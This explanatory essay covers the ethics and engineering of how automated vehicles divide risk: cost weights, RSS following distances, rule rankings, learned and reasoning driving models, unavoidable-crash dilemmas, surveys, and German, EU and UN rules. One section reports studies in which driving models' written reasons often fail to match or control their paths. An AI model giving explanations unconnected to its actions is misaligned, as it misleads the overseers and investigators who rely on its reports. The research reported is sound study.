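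Participants gave cyclists only slightly more room than they gave a car with one occupant, and the difference could have been due to chance. They also moved the automated car towards the cyclist when the vehicle on the other side carried more people. Every collision in this experiment was fatal for everyone, so the results don't show whether people take into account how easily cyclists get hurt. On a real street, a knock that dents a car door can kill a cyclist, and people who had that in mind might leave more space.

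*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended this kind of experiment to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries. The answers were strikingly similar across countries. Participants again weighed both the probability and the severity of a crash, and again did not treat cyclists significantly differently. If the similarity across countries is confirmed, cultural difference is a weaker reason to let each manufacturer choose the weights than Geisslinger and colleagues assumed when they allowed for local settings.

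### Who should set the weights

The companies that make automated vehicles currently decide how to divide risk between road users, and they have an incentive to favour the people who pay for the ride. Google's patents show that engineers have considered protecting both the car's occupants and other road users. One describes a car that moves away from a large vehicle such as a lorry for its own safety, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other side. The same patent also describes a car that leaves more room for vulnerable road users. Other patents from Google and Waymo describe adding up penalties for possible accidents, including the danger to pedestrians, but don't specify who decides how large each penalty should be. A patent doesn't show what software a company uses, and no company appears to have published the weights in its planner.

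Buyers could choose instead, perhaps through a setting in the car. An expert group advising the European Commission recommended giving users more choice, and Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that individuals might want different ethical settings. Choice makes sense for comfort, or for how much delay passengers will accept to reduce their own risk, but much less sense for dividing risk between a passenger and a cyclist, because the cyclist has no say in the setting. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, so in practice the operator would choose for the whole fleet.

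The law has begun to protect people outside the car. According to Geisslinger, European Union rules of August 2022 forbid a fully automated vehicle from ranking the lives of people outside it below those of its occupants. They also forbid weighting lives by personal characteristics and require the vehicle to take account of how vulnerable each road user is. A selfish planner would break the first rule. Planners that minimise total risk, equalise risk or give priority to the worst-off would all seem to satisfy it, but they can still give the cyclist different amounts of room.

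Most safety law limits how much risk a vehicle may create, not how that risk is divided between road users. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the UN and EU rules are based on the absence of "unreasonable risk", mainly to human life and limb, while parts of the German rules read as though no risk at all were acceptable. A limit on unreasonable risk leaves the maker free to decide who bears the risk that remains.

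Legislators would struggle to prescribe exact weights, because each planner measures risk in its own way and a learned driving policy may have no separate weights to regulate. Geisslinger proposes two other methods. Regulators could require companies to disclose how their software meets the ethical requirements, which would work best for software that people can interpret. Or they could test vehicles in situations where the principles lead to clearly different paths. Some of the simulated scenarios would suit this, since the paths favoured under two of the principles were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. A regulator could also measure how much room a vehicle leaves when it passes a cyclist, with and without oncoming traffic, and compare that with the company's stated priorities.

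## Traffic rules, learned driving and the values inside them

Besides setting weights in a planner, engineers can build values into a car by writing rules it must follow regardless of the weights, or by training a network on examples to do most of the driving. Someone has to choose the numbers in the written rules and decide which rule takes priority when two conflict. People make similar choices for a learned driving policy, but earlier and less visibly, when they select the recordings and design the training.

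### A formula for following distance

The best-known written rules are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not assume that others will give it right of way, and it must take care where it can't see far. It must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

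For the first rule, they imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes to a stop. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

where *v* and *w* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the rear car's acceleration during that time, *b* is its braking and *c* is the front car's braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

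Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8 m/s². The gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the engineers assume their car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls to 22 metres. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,600 vehicles an hour at the first spacing and 2,700 at the second. The braking assumption therefore affects both how cautious the car is and how much traffic the road can carry.

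When the gap falls below *d*, the situation is dangerous under RSS, and after its response time the rear car must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never hit the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *c*. They wanted a proof because demonstrating safety through mileage alone seemed hopeless. Showing a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, roughly 150 times what Waymo has driven, and they argue that any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

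The proof depends on the numbers in the formula, and if they are wrong, two cars can both follow the rules and still collide. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), which reports on a project to check RSS independently, finds that braking ability and road conditions vary widely and that the car has to measure them correctly. For example, if the front car brakes on dry tarmac and the rear car reaches a wet patch where it can manage only 3 m/s², the rear car needs 59 metres, not 40.

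Assuming the worst about everybody isn't practical either. If *c* were infinite, the car would treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the 40-metre gap would grow to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the values, which developers can adjust to each place, as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". The engineering association IEEE (2024) published guidance on choosing reasonable values for what other road users might do. A 2025 amendment to its standard on these assumptions covers lane changes and more types of road user.

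Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than a method of driving. A separate program can therefore apply it to any planner, including a learned one. Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* lists RSS among the company's current safety frameworks, along with an independent "Guardian" layer that checks every driving decision.

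### Ranking the rules

A car often can't follow every rule at once, so engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, ranked the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes their system, in which the rules can come from traffic law, common sense or ethics. Two rules may have equal priority or no ranking between them, as *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains.

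In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the software compares two paths by the most important rule each one breaks, and prefers the path whose rule ranks lower. If the two rules rank equally, it chooses the path with the smaller breach. If the breaches are also equal, it compares the next most important rules. In a simple case from *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a car breaks its minimum-speed rule at a stop sign because the stop-sign rule ranks higher.

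Take a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. Each of its options breaks one rule.

| Path | Leave the cyclist 1.5 m | Don't cross the solid line | Keep up a reasonable speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| Pass within the lane | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Pass in the opposite lane | Kept | Broken | Kept |

If the rules are ranked from left to right, the car stays behind the cyclist until the line ends, but swapping the last two rules makes it cross the line.

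Ranking protects the cyclist better than a weighted sum. In the earlier example, 17 cents of delay outweighed 3 cents of risk, but no amount of delay can outweigh a higher-ranked rule. However, a top rule of "minimise risk to others" would keep the car parked for ever, so each rule has to state how much is enough. Someone still has to choose the 1.5 metres, and that choice settles much of the trade-off between risk and delay that a weight would have settled.

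The right order of rules also depends on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for ranked rules, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may need to put progress above lane rules and drive against traffic. It offers its own rankings only as baselines. A wrong order can be dangerous, as Waymo found when its software ranked keeping out of a school bus's way above staying stopped for it.

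### Breaking a rule for a good reason

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put almost the same problem to 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from academia and six from industry. In the study's video, an automated car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty for the moment, and the passenger has an important meeting.

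Only one specialist, the one whose field is law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, even if it had to cross the line, because a car stuck behind a cyclist holds up traffic, frustrates its passengers and may make the cyclist nervous. The questions asked what would happen next, and only some of the 18 participants also said what should happen, so the others can't all be counted as favouring overtaking. Five expected the human to take over and overtake, which isn't possible in a robotaxi without a steering wheel.

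Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews:

- The car must always put safety first.
- Where strict obedience to the law would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do the practical thing, provided that it is fully safe.
- Obeying the law remains the default, with carefully limited exceptions.

These are sensible, but they leave the hardest part unresolved. The specialists cited safety as a reason both for staying behind (overtaking is risky) and for overtaking (blocking traffic is risky). The line itself is a safety measure, and according to the description of the video, no safe passing zone is visible. One specialist wanted automated cars to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers ignore it, but also to match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. Both views are defensible, but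 a programmer would need to know when each applies.

An exception is easier to defend if it has a testable condition. Suppose the car is doing 40 km/h and the cyclist 20, and the car has to gain 25 metres to pass and pull back in. That takes about 4.5 seconds, during which the car covers 50 metres and an oncoming vehicle at 60 km/h would cover 75. The rule could therefore allow the car to cross the line only if it can see at least 125 metres of empty road, plus a margin. On many roads with a double line it would never see that far, so it would have to wait behind the cyclist.

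### Learning from recordings and rewards

A learned driving policy acquires its behaviour through training and has no list of rules to rank. In imitation learning, engineers record people driving and train a network to reproduce the drivers' paths. Each training step adjusts the network's numerical weights to bring its path closer to the recorded one. The network scores well for matching the driver, whether or not the driver was right, so if most of the drivers passed cyclists with a metre to spare or rolled through stop signs, the car will tend to do the same.

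A network that imitates good driving can also learn the wrong lesson from it. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which publishes an open training recipe for driving networks, lists this "copycat problem" as one of the main difficulties. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing, so a network given its own recent motion can score well by repeating it. It may then stay stopped when the light turns green, because stopped cars in the recordings usually stayed stopped from one moment to the next.

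Choosing which recordings to train on is also a value judgement. The chip company NVIDIA trained its driving model Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of driving, which, according to KE:SAI, it probably selected from more than a million. Leaving out every hour in which the driver was speeding would produce a car that drives differently.

In reinforcement learning, the software tries out many ways of driving, usually in simulation, and gets a score for each, called a reward. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. People write the reward, which can penalise delay and injury as a cost function does. A planner uses its cost function for every decision on the road, but developers need the reward only during training. The car carries only the trained network, whose weights combine the effects of the reward, the practice scenes and any earlier training by imitation. An engineer who wanted the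 car to give twice as much weight to a cyclist's safety would have to change the reward, retrain the network and test whether the car left cyclists more room, rather than just double a number in its software.

### Models that give reasons

Imitation works worst in rare situations, because the recordings contain few examples to copy. Developers have tried to solve this with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, generate a short text about the scene and produce a path. NVIDIA built the model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) on a language model already trained on images and text about the physical world, which gives it some information about things that seldom appear in driving recordings.

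NVIDIA first trained the model to produce paths, then to explain them. Each example in the explanation data links a driving decision to its causes, such as stopping because a pedestrian is on the crossing. People wrote some of the explanations, and other AI models, such as GPT-5, wrote the rest. The instructions ruled out vague advice to be cautious and causes the car could not yet have seen.

The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, with a reward in three parts. The first was a score from 0 to 5 for the written reason, which another AI model gave by comparing it with a reference answer. The second measured whether the path matched the reason, and the third measured the quality of the path itself. The driving model produced several answers for each scene, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Much of the judgement about good driving came from the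 reference answers, because a reason that disagreed with them got a low mark even if it was better.

The model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. It drove a real car on city streets with a delay of 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 72 km/h travels two metres. These are NVIDIA's own results, and the percentages are relative, so they don't show how often the model still left the road.

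In August 2026 NVIDIA released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use. According to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, the model outputs its chain of reasoning and driving intention along with the path, to help developers check its decisions. Model size remains a practical problem. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) covers how to run such models on a car's own computer and within the time it has to respond.

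KE:SAI scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator, even though its network has only 68 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for Alpamayo 1.5. It trains in under a day on one machine with eight processors. Its score is a good argument against assuming that written reasoning improves driving in general. It is weaker evidence about very unusual scenes, where language ought to help most, because any one test can include only a sample of them.

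### Whether the stated reasons move the car

A model may write that it is slowing for a pedestrian even if the pedestrian is not why the car slowed. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) tested the link between written reasoning and planning by training driving models with and without the reasoning. Removing it made little difference to their planning scores, but removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them a lot. This shows that a model can learn to plan without written reasoning, but not whether a model that does write reasons uses them.

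Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much a driving model's written reasons affect its path. They let four models write their reasons, edited the text, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

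In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing its meaning had about 3%. Their output seems to depend on having some text, but only slightly on its content. In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. This is a larger effect than the percentages suggest, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change. The most effective edit moved the end of the path about two metres more than a rewording did.

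Manalu and colleagues then checked whether each model's path matched the direction given in its unaltered text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of recordings and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo 1.5's did in 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. They judged direction by the side the path ended on, so a small move to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction. This may explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

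The models' descriptions of the scene were more reliable. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a model had given as the reason for its path, the model's new text no longer mentioned it. But the new path didn't always match the new reason.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which things in a scene matter. When a car passes a green light, for example, the light is the reason it can go, a pedestrian waiting by the crossing would matter if they stepped out, and a car parked at the roadside is irrelevant. The researchers put 7,285 questions about such distinctions to 13 models. The best model got 70.6% right, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing.

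The best model, Cosmos-Reason-2, was general-purpose. Alpamayo 1.5, which is built on the same language model, scored 36.9%, although answers in the wrong format counted as errors and may account for part of the drop. In the four pairs that Chembu and colleagues could match by language model, driving training lowered scores by 2 to 34 percentage points. They attribute the losses to the rewards used in training, because the losses were largest where training tied a model's reasoning to recorded paths and smallest where it scored the answers separately.

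Models that answered more questions correctly didn't predict paths any better, though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasons with contradictory ones, and its path didn't change at all. They tried this on only one scene, so Manalu's larger experiment, in which the path did change, is better evidence.

### Do these models understand the road better?

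A model that can write "children are getting off the bus" can give at least part of the human label that Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy thought a machine could not. The erased-object test suggests these descriptions depend on what the cameras show. Such models probably narrow the gap between human and machine recognition.

There is much less evidence that the models' stated reasons determine their actions. A learner who said "left" and went right half the time would fail a driving test, though it would be unfair to demand perfect agreement between explanation and action, since people also misreport why they braked. Until a developer has shown, with edits like Manalu's, that the text controls what the car does, crash investigators shouldn't treat it as a record of why the car did something.

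Some developers use the language model for a narrower task. According to TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mobileye is working on a slower "social intelligence" layer that interprets the scene and advises a conventional planner. The layer can make the planner more cautious, discourage overtaking or favour giving way, but it can't steer or brake. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model to adjust safety margins like those in RSS, because no fixed set of margins suits all conditions.

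With this arrangement, engineers can see how the model's interpretation affected the car's driving. If the model recognised wet leaves and lowered the assumed braking from 6 to 4 m/s², the following distance in the earlier example would grow from 22 metres to 40, and the car could log the change. The model could also misinterpret the road and shorten the gap, so a careful designer would set a minimum that the model can't override.

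## Collisions that cannot be avoided

Most of the risks a planner divides among road users never lead to injuries. In rare cases, though, a collision is nearly certain and the vehicle can affect only how it happens. Patrick Lin and Noah Goodall argue that someone must decide in advance how the car should crash in such cases, and that this is a moral decision.

*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) argues that automated cars should be programmed for unavoidable collisions. A car is heavy and fast, so it can't always stop for something that suddenly changes direction. Handing control to a passenger rarely helps, because people take too long to turn their attention to the road. The software is therefore left to control the crash, and it can compare different combinations of braking and steering, which a panicking driver can't. Designers who leave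 such cases out of the program still influence who gets hurt, but they give up the chance to make that outcome justifiable.

In one example, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for an automated car with five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, all five will die. If it swerves onto the pavement, it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian.

### The comparison with the trolley problem

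The example resembles a famous thought experiment. A runaway trolley will kill five people on the track unless a bystander pulls a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may pull the switch. Most also think it would be wrong to save the five by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, although the numbers are the same. Many philosophers use "the trolley problem" to mean the puzzle of explaining that difference.

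Nyholm and Smids agree with Lin and Goodall that cars need programming for crashes, but they think the trolley problem is a poor guide to how to do it. The person at the switch decides alone, on the spot and from very few facts. With an automated car, people make the important decision much earlier, when they choose how the software will respond. Nyholm and Smids want citizens, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and carmakers to negotiate that choice, considering anything they find relevant. The timing may even affect which principle is right, since aiming for the fewest expected deaths is easier to defend as a policy for a fleet than as a standard for judging one driver in an emergency.

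Trolley cases also leave out responsibility. The philosopher Allen Wood pointed out that real railways keep bystanders away from the switches, and that the law would hold anyone who meddled with a switch responsible for the deaths. After a car crash, the people involved want to know who was at fault. Those at fault might include the company that sold the car, the people using it and the society that allowed it on the road.

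Finally, the person at the switch knows exactly what will happen, while the car facing the truck doesn't know how heavy the truck's load is, how slippery the road is, whether the truck driver is about to steer back or whether the pedestrian will jump clear. Nyholm and Smids ask whether it would be wrong to swerve if the chance of killing the pedestrian were 10%, or only 1%. Many people who would refuse to cause a certain death might accept a 1% risk, and the trolley problem doesn't help in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

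The difference in timing seems to be the weakest objection to the comparison, because philosophers can easily write thought experiments about decisions made in advance. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that Frances Kamm did so in 1996. She imagined a self-driving ambulance whose programmers had to choose whether it would always rush dying patients to hospital, even if that meant running into pedestrians, or never do so. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* adds that an unrealistic case can still be useful, so critics have to show why a particular difference stops a judgement about the trolley from applying to the car. Nyholm now thinks the comparison is always at least indirectly useful, because listing the differences shows what matters in real crashes.

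The difference about certainty is much more damaging, but it doesn't remove the moral choice. Suppose the head-on crash would give each of the five passengers a 40% chance of dying (an invented figure), or two expected deaths in total. A planner that minimised expected deaths would swerve even if the pedestrian were certain to die. A designer who thinks the pedestrian should not have to die for the passengers would need to limit the risk the car may impose on the pedestrian, and sensor data can't determine that limit. Lin and Goodall are therefore right that designers can't avoid the moral question, and Nyholm and Smids are right that it concerns how much risk the car may impose on one person to protect others, and who is responsible for the result.

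### What a car can do in the last second

Braking is usually the most useful thing a car can do before an unavoidable collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead, one second away. If the car brakes hard after a half-second delay, as in the kerb example, it would hit the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's curve for American adults, that cuts the chance of a serious injury from 55% to 24%.

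Swerving helps less often than the thought experiments suggest. This example assumes that the tyres can slow the car or push it sideways at 7 metres per second squared, but can't do both at full strength. Moving two metres to the side takes about three quarters of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 10.5 metres. Stopping takes just under 14 metres. The car can stop for a pedestrian who is further away than that when it begins to respond, but it can't move aside in time for one closer than 10.5 metres. Swerving therefore prevents a collision that braking wouldn't only if the pedestrian is in the three metres or so between those distances.

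Even at the near end of that strip, braking in a straight line would reduce the impact speed to about 24 km/h, with roughly an 11% chance of serious injury. It would be hard to justify steering into somebody else to avoid that risk. But at 100 km/h the strip is 34 metres long, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to speed. Real dilemmas are therefore more likely on fast roads than on shopping streets. These figures are rough, since brakes and steering take time to build up force.

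Braking also gives the car facing the truck a third option. If a two-tonne car and a 20-tonne truck meet head-on at 50 km/h each, the car's speed changes by about 91 km/h. If the car stops first, the change is about 45 km/h, even if the truck driver doesn't brake. The passengers would still be in serious danger, but the choice would no longer be between five certain deaths and one.

A car programmed to choose its victims would also need more information about them than it can usually get. Nyholm and Smids suggest that face recognition might give a reasonable estimate of the pedestrian's age, but the car could only guess at his health. The passengers' chances depend on their age, their health, and whether they are drunk or wearing seat belts. The car may have only some of this information. A camera may be able to count pedestrians in plain view, but it can't reliably count the people in an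 oncoming van.

Braking hard and staying in lane is therefore a sensible default. It needs little information, and other people can predict it. In the Leeds simulator experiment described earlier, most drivers crashed when they couldn't tell which way an oncoming car would go. The default isn't neutral, though, because it leaves the danger with whoever is in front. The vehicle should swerve instead when the next lane is clearly empty, since that harms nobody.

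Neither the Tempe crash nor the Santa Monica collision involved a choice between victims. Better prediction might have prevented the Tempe crash, and a lower speed might have prevented the Santa Monica collision. Such improvements would probably prevent far more deaths than a better rule for choosing between people.

### What people want the car to do

Researchers have put these dilemmas to the public anyway, partly because people may refuse to use cars whose behaviour they find unacceptable. In the best-known early surveys, published in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people whether a car should kill its own passenger to save pedestrians, and whether they would buy a car that did. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* presents the study to students using the example of a car that sacrifices a passenger to save ten other people.

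The six online surveys had 1,928 participants in the United States. In one of them, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants didn't want such a car for themselves. In another survey, participants rated how likely they were to buy an automated car from 0 to 100. The median was 59 if the government did not regulate the car's choice and 21 if it required the car to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a rule to save the most lives could lead to more deaths overall if it discouraged people from buying a safer kind of car.

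This is good evidence that people judge a car differently when they imagine sitting in it, but weaker evidence about sales, because participants were thinking about a certain death that a real buyer would probably never face rather than price or convenience. Robotaxi passengers might reasonably care more about their total chance of being hurt on the trip, which the car's rule for dilemmas would hardly change.

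The same research group then built the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors cartoons of an automated car whose brakes had failed. Visitors chose between two outcomes, such as killing three grandfathers or four toddlers. The researchers varied the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, whether they were inside the car, and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports the results, based on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

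The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. Nyholm reports that people in different countries differed on how far to favour the young and on whether breaking a traffic law should make someone more liable to be killed. Awad and colleagues sorted the countries into three broad groups, and the preference for the young was weaker in the group that included many East Asian countries. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

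The Moral Machine collected forty million answers, but that number doesn't correct for bias in who answered or in how the researchers framed the questions. The participants were volunteers who had found the website, and those who gave details about themselves were mostly young, educated men. Every outcome was certain, and participants had to pick a victim. Krügel and Uhl, who asked about small risks instead of certain deaths, found little disagreement between countries. They didn't ask about age or law-breaking, so their findings don't contradict the Moral Machine's, but do suggest that some of the cultural disagreement concerns choices that cars seldom face.

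Surveys also give people time to think. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld et al., 2017) tested quicker decisions. Its 105 participants steered a virtual car along a two-lane road with an object, animal or person in each lane, and had to hit one of the two. They had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others. A simple model that gave each kind of obstacle a single value predicted their choices well. Their choices were less consistent when they had only one second.

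Sütfeld and colleagues see that inconsistency as a reason to let software decide. Their argument is reasonable, because people's considered choices are probably a better guide than their rushed ones. But participants knew that nobody would be hurt, and they could not save everyone by braking. The experiment shows how people choose when forced to, but not what they do in an ordinary emergency, when drivers mostly try to stop.

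### Whether surveys should guide design

Awad and colleagues argue that ethicists' work would be useless if the public rejected it and kept driving ordinary cars. The philosopher John Harris objects that society should settle life-and-death questions through slow legal and moral deliberation, not through gut reactions to cartoons. He also objects to machines that select some people to die, as if to punish them. Nassim JafariNaimi, another critic Nyholm discusses, thinks these dilemmas reduce ethics to counting and leave out uncertainty and the long-term effects of a decision.

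Awad and colleagues disagree with Harris less than it seems. They ask people who write ethical rules for machines to take account of public morality, but they do not ask engineers to program the survey's results into cars. Lawmakers can consider those results as part of the deliberation that Harris wants. His objection does rule out programming the preferences directly, because a car would then protect a fit executive before an unfit homeless person, both of whom were characters in the Moral Machine.

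Many people may not want cars to choose whom to spare by personal traits. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) gave participants a third option, treating both sides equally, and most chose it when the two sides differed in traits such as age, sex or social status. Some of the preferences found in the Moral Machine experiment therefore seem to come from forcing people to choose one side. A majority preference for equal treatment would also fit the laws that European countries have written.

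### Germany's rules

Germany's government set up an ethics commission on automated and connected driving, which published 20 rules in 2017. The ninth covers unavoidable accidents and strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Finally, it forbids people involved in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing people who are not.

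The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries can be reconciled by applying them at different times. Before anyone knows who will be in danger, a company is allowed to choose software that lowers everybody's chance of injury. Once the car faces particular people, it must not sacrifice one person to save five. This reading is plausible but hard to program, because the policy the company chose in advance also determines the car's path in the emergency.

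The last part of the rule does seem to settle the truck example. The passengers are taking part in traffic and the pedestrian on the pavement is not, so the car must not swerve into the pedestrian, even to save five people. The answer is less clear for a cyclist in the next lane, who is also taking part in traffic but creates much less danger than a car.

Germany wrote some of this into its road traffic act in 2021. Section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm and to give the protection of human life the highest priority. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not include any "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (in translation). bidt lists the act and the commission's code among the rules that exclude decisions based on such characteristics.

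The act did not include the commission's sentences about offsetting victims against one another and sacrificing uninvolved people. The number of people in danger is not a personal characteristic, so the act's provision on personal characteristics does not by itself prevent a car from taking that number into account. A German court might still prohibit this on constitutional grounds, since the commission's ban on offsetting reflects a long-standing view in German law that the state may not weigh one life against several.

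### The European Union's rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles throughout the EU. Its Annex II requires the driving system to brake or steer away when there is a risk of collision. When some risk to human life can't be avoided, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside". These rules are still in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 by changing definitions and adding rules for automated parking, but it did not change Annex II.

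The rule on people inside and outside forbids a selfish planner, but it doesn't settle the truck example because its wording allows two readings. A car that counted every life equally would swerve to save five people rather than one, and its maker could say that the car had not ranked the pedestrian below the passengers. The pedestrian's family could answer that the car had killed him to protect the people inside. The rule also doesn't stop a maker from giving extra protection to people outside the car.

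Under a further provision, the strategy for avoiding or softening a collision "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users are, which is weaker than the "shall" used in the other two. Vulnerability can come from the mode of travel, as it does for a cyclist, but it can also come from a personal characteristic such as age. A car could presumably slow down earlier for an 80-year-old in ordinary traffic, since the ban on weighting personal characteristics applies only when a risk to life is unavoidable. The regulation doesn't define when a risk becomes unavoidable.

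The Commission's research centre has published guidance on the regulation, but none of it explains these rules. Neither *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) nor the second addendum of the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) includes guidance on the part of Annex II that contains them. Companies must analyse how their system makes decisions in emergency manoeuvres, and the approval authority can inspect that analysis. The authority could therefore ask what a car would do about the truck, but the regulation gives no correct answer to compare with the company's.

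The 2026 amendment deals with the problem in automated parking by keeping cars slow. The manufacturer must set a maximum speed of 30 km/h or less, and the car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, including anyone who cuts in or crosses. At 10 km/h, hard braking stops a car in just over half a metre, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. Legislators can demand this in a car park, where driving slowly adds a minute or two to a trip, but the same rule on a main road would stop traffic.

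### The United Nations text

The UN rules of June 2026 take a more general approach. The law firm Sidley quotes the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*: "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity". Under the draft, the system's driving also "shall not cause a collision". Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements.

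The word "severity" could refer to the impact speed, the worst injury, the number of people hurt or the total harm. If a car can either hit one cyclist at 40 km/h or run into a van and slightly injure four people, which collision is less severe depends on the measure used. The requirement to "aim" to reduce severity is also easier to meet than a requirement to reduce it. These distinctions matter little for a car that can only brake in its lane, because a slower impact is less severe on every measure.

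One part of the UN package, a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, isn't yet binding. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July describes it as a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months (by the end of January 2027). Experts are also drafting a document on how to interpret the rules, and they expect a vote on it in March, according to a GlobalAutoRegs session record.

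That document could define severity, or state whether a car may count the people in danger. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) argue that laws on automated driving should give companies enough legal certainty without overregulating them. A short clarification would provide that certainty here without prescribing a formula. Regulators could require a car to brake first and forbid it to steer towards a person who was not already in danger. This rule would follow the German commission on the truck example and require no information that the car lacks. Until regulators clarify this, two companies could program opposite responses to the truck, and each could argue that its car was mitigating the severity of the collision.

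## Stopping safely, remote staff and the people on board

Automated vehicles rarely have to choose between victims, but they regularly reach a point where they can't or shouldn't carry on. A sensor may fail, fog may come down or the traffic lights may go out. The vehicle then has to slow down, stop where it is, pull over, ask a remote assistant for help or ask someone on board to drive. Engineers call this response the fallback.

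A fallback without a human driver normally ends in a "minimal risk condition". BSI, the British standards body, first defined this as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised" (*Minimal risk condition*, 2020). Five months later it changed the definition to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The newer wording is more accurate, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is stable but still in a very dangerous place. The UN rules call this a "mitigated risk condition".

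### Choosing where to stop

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, sorted faults into five levels, which it included in an engineering report filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| Level | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
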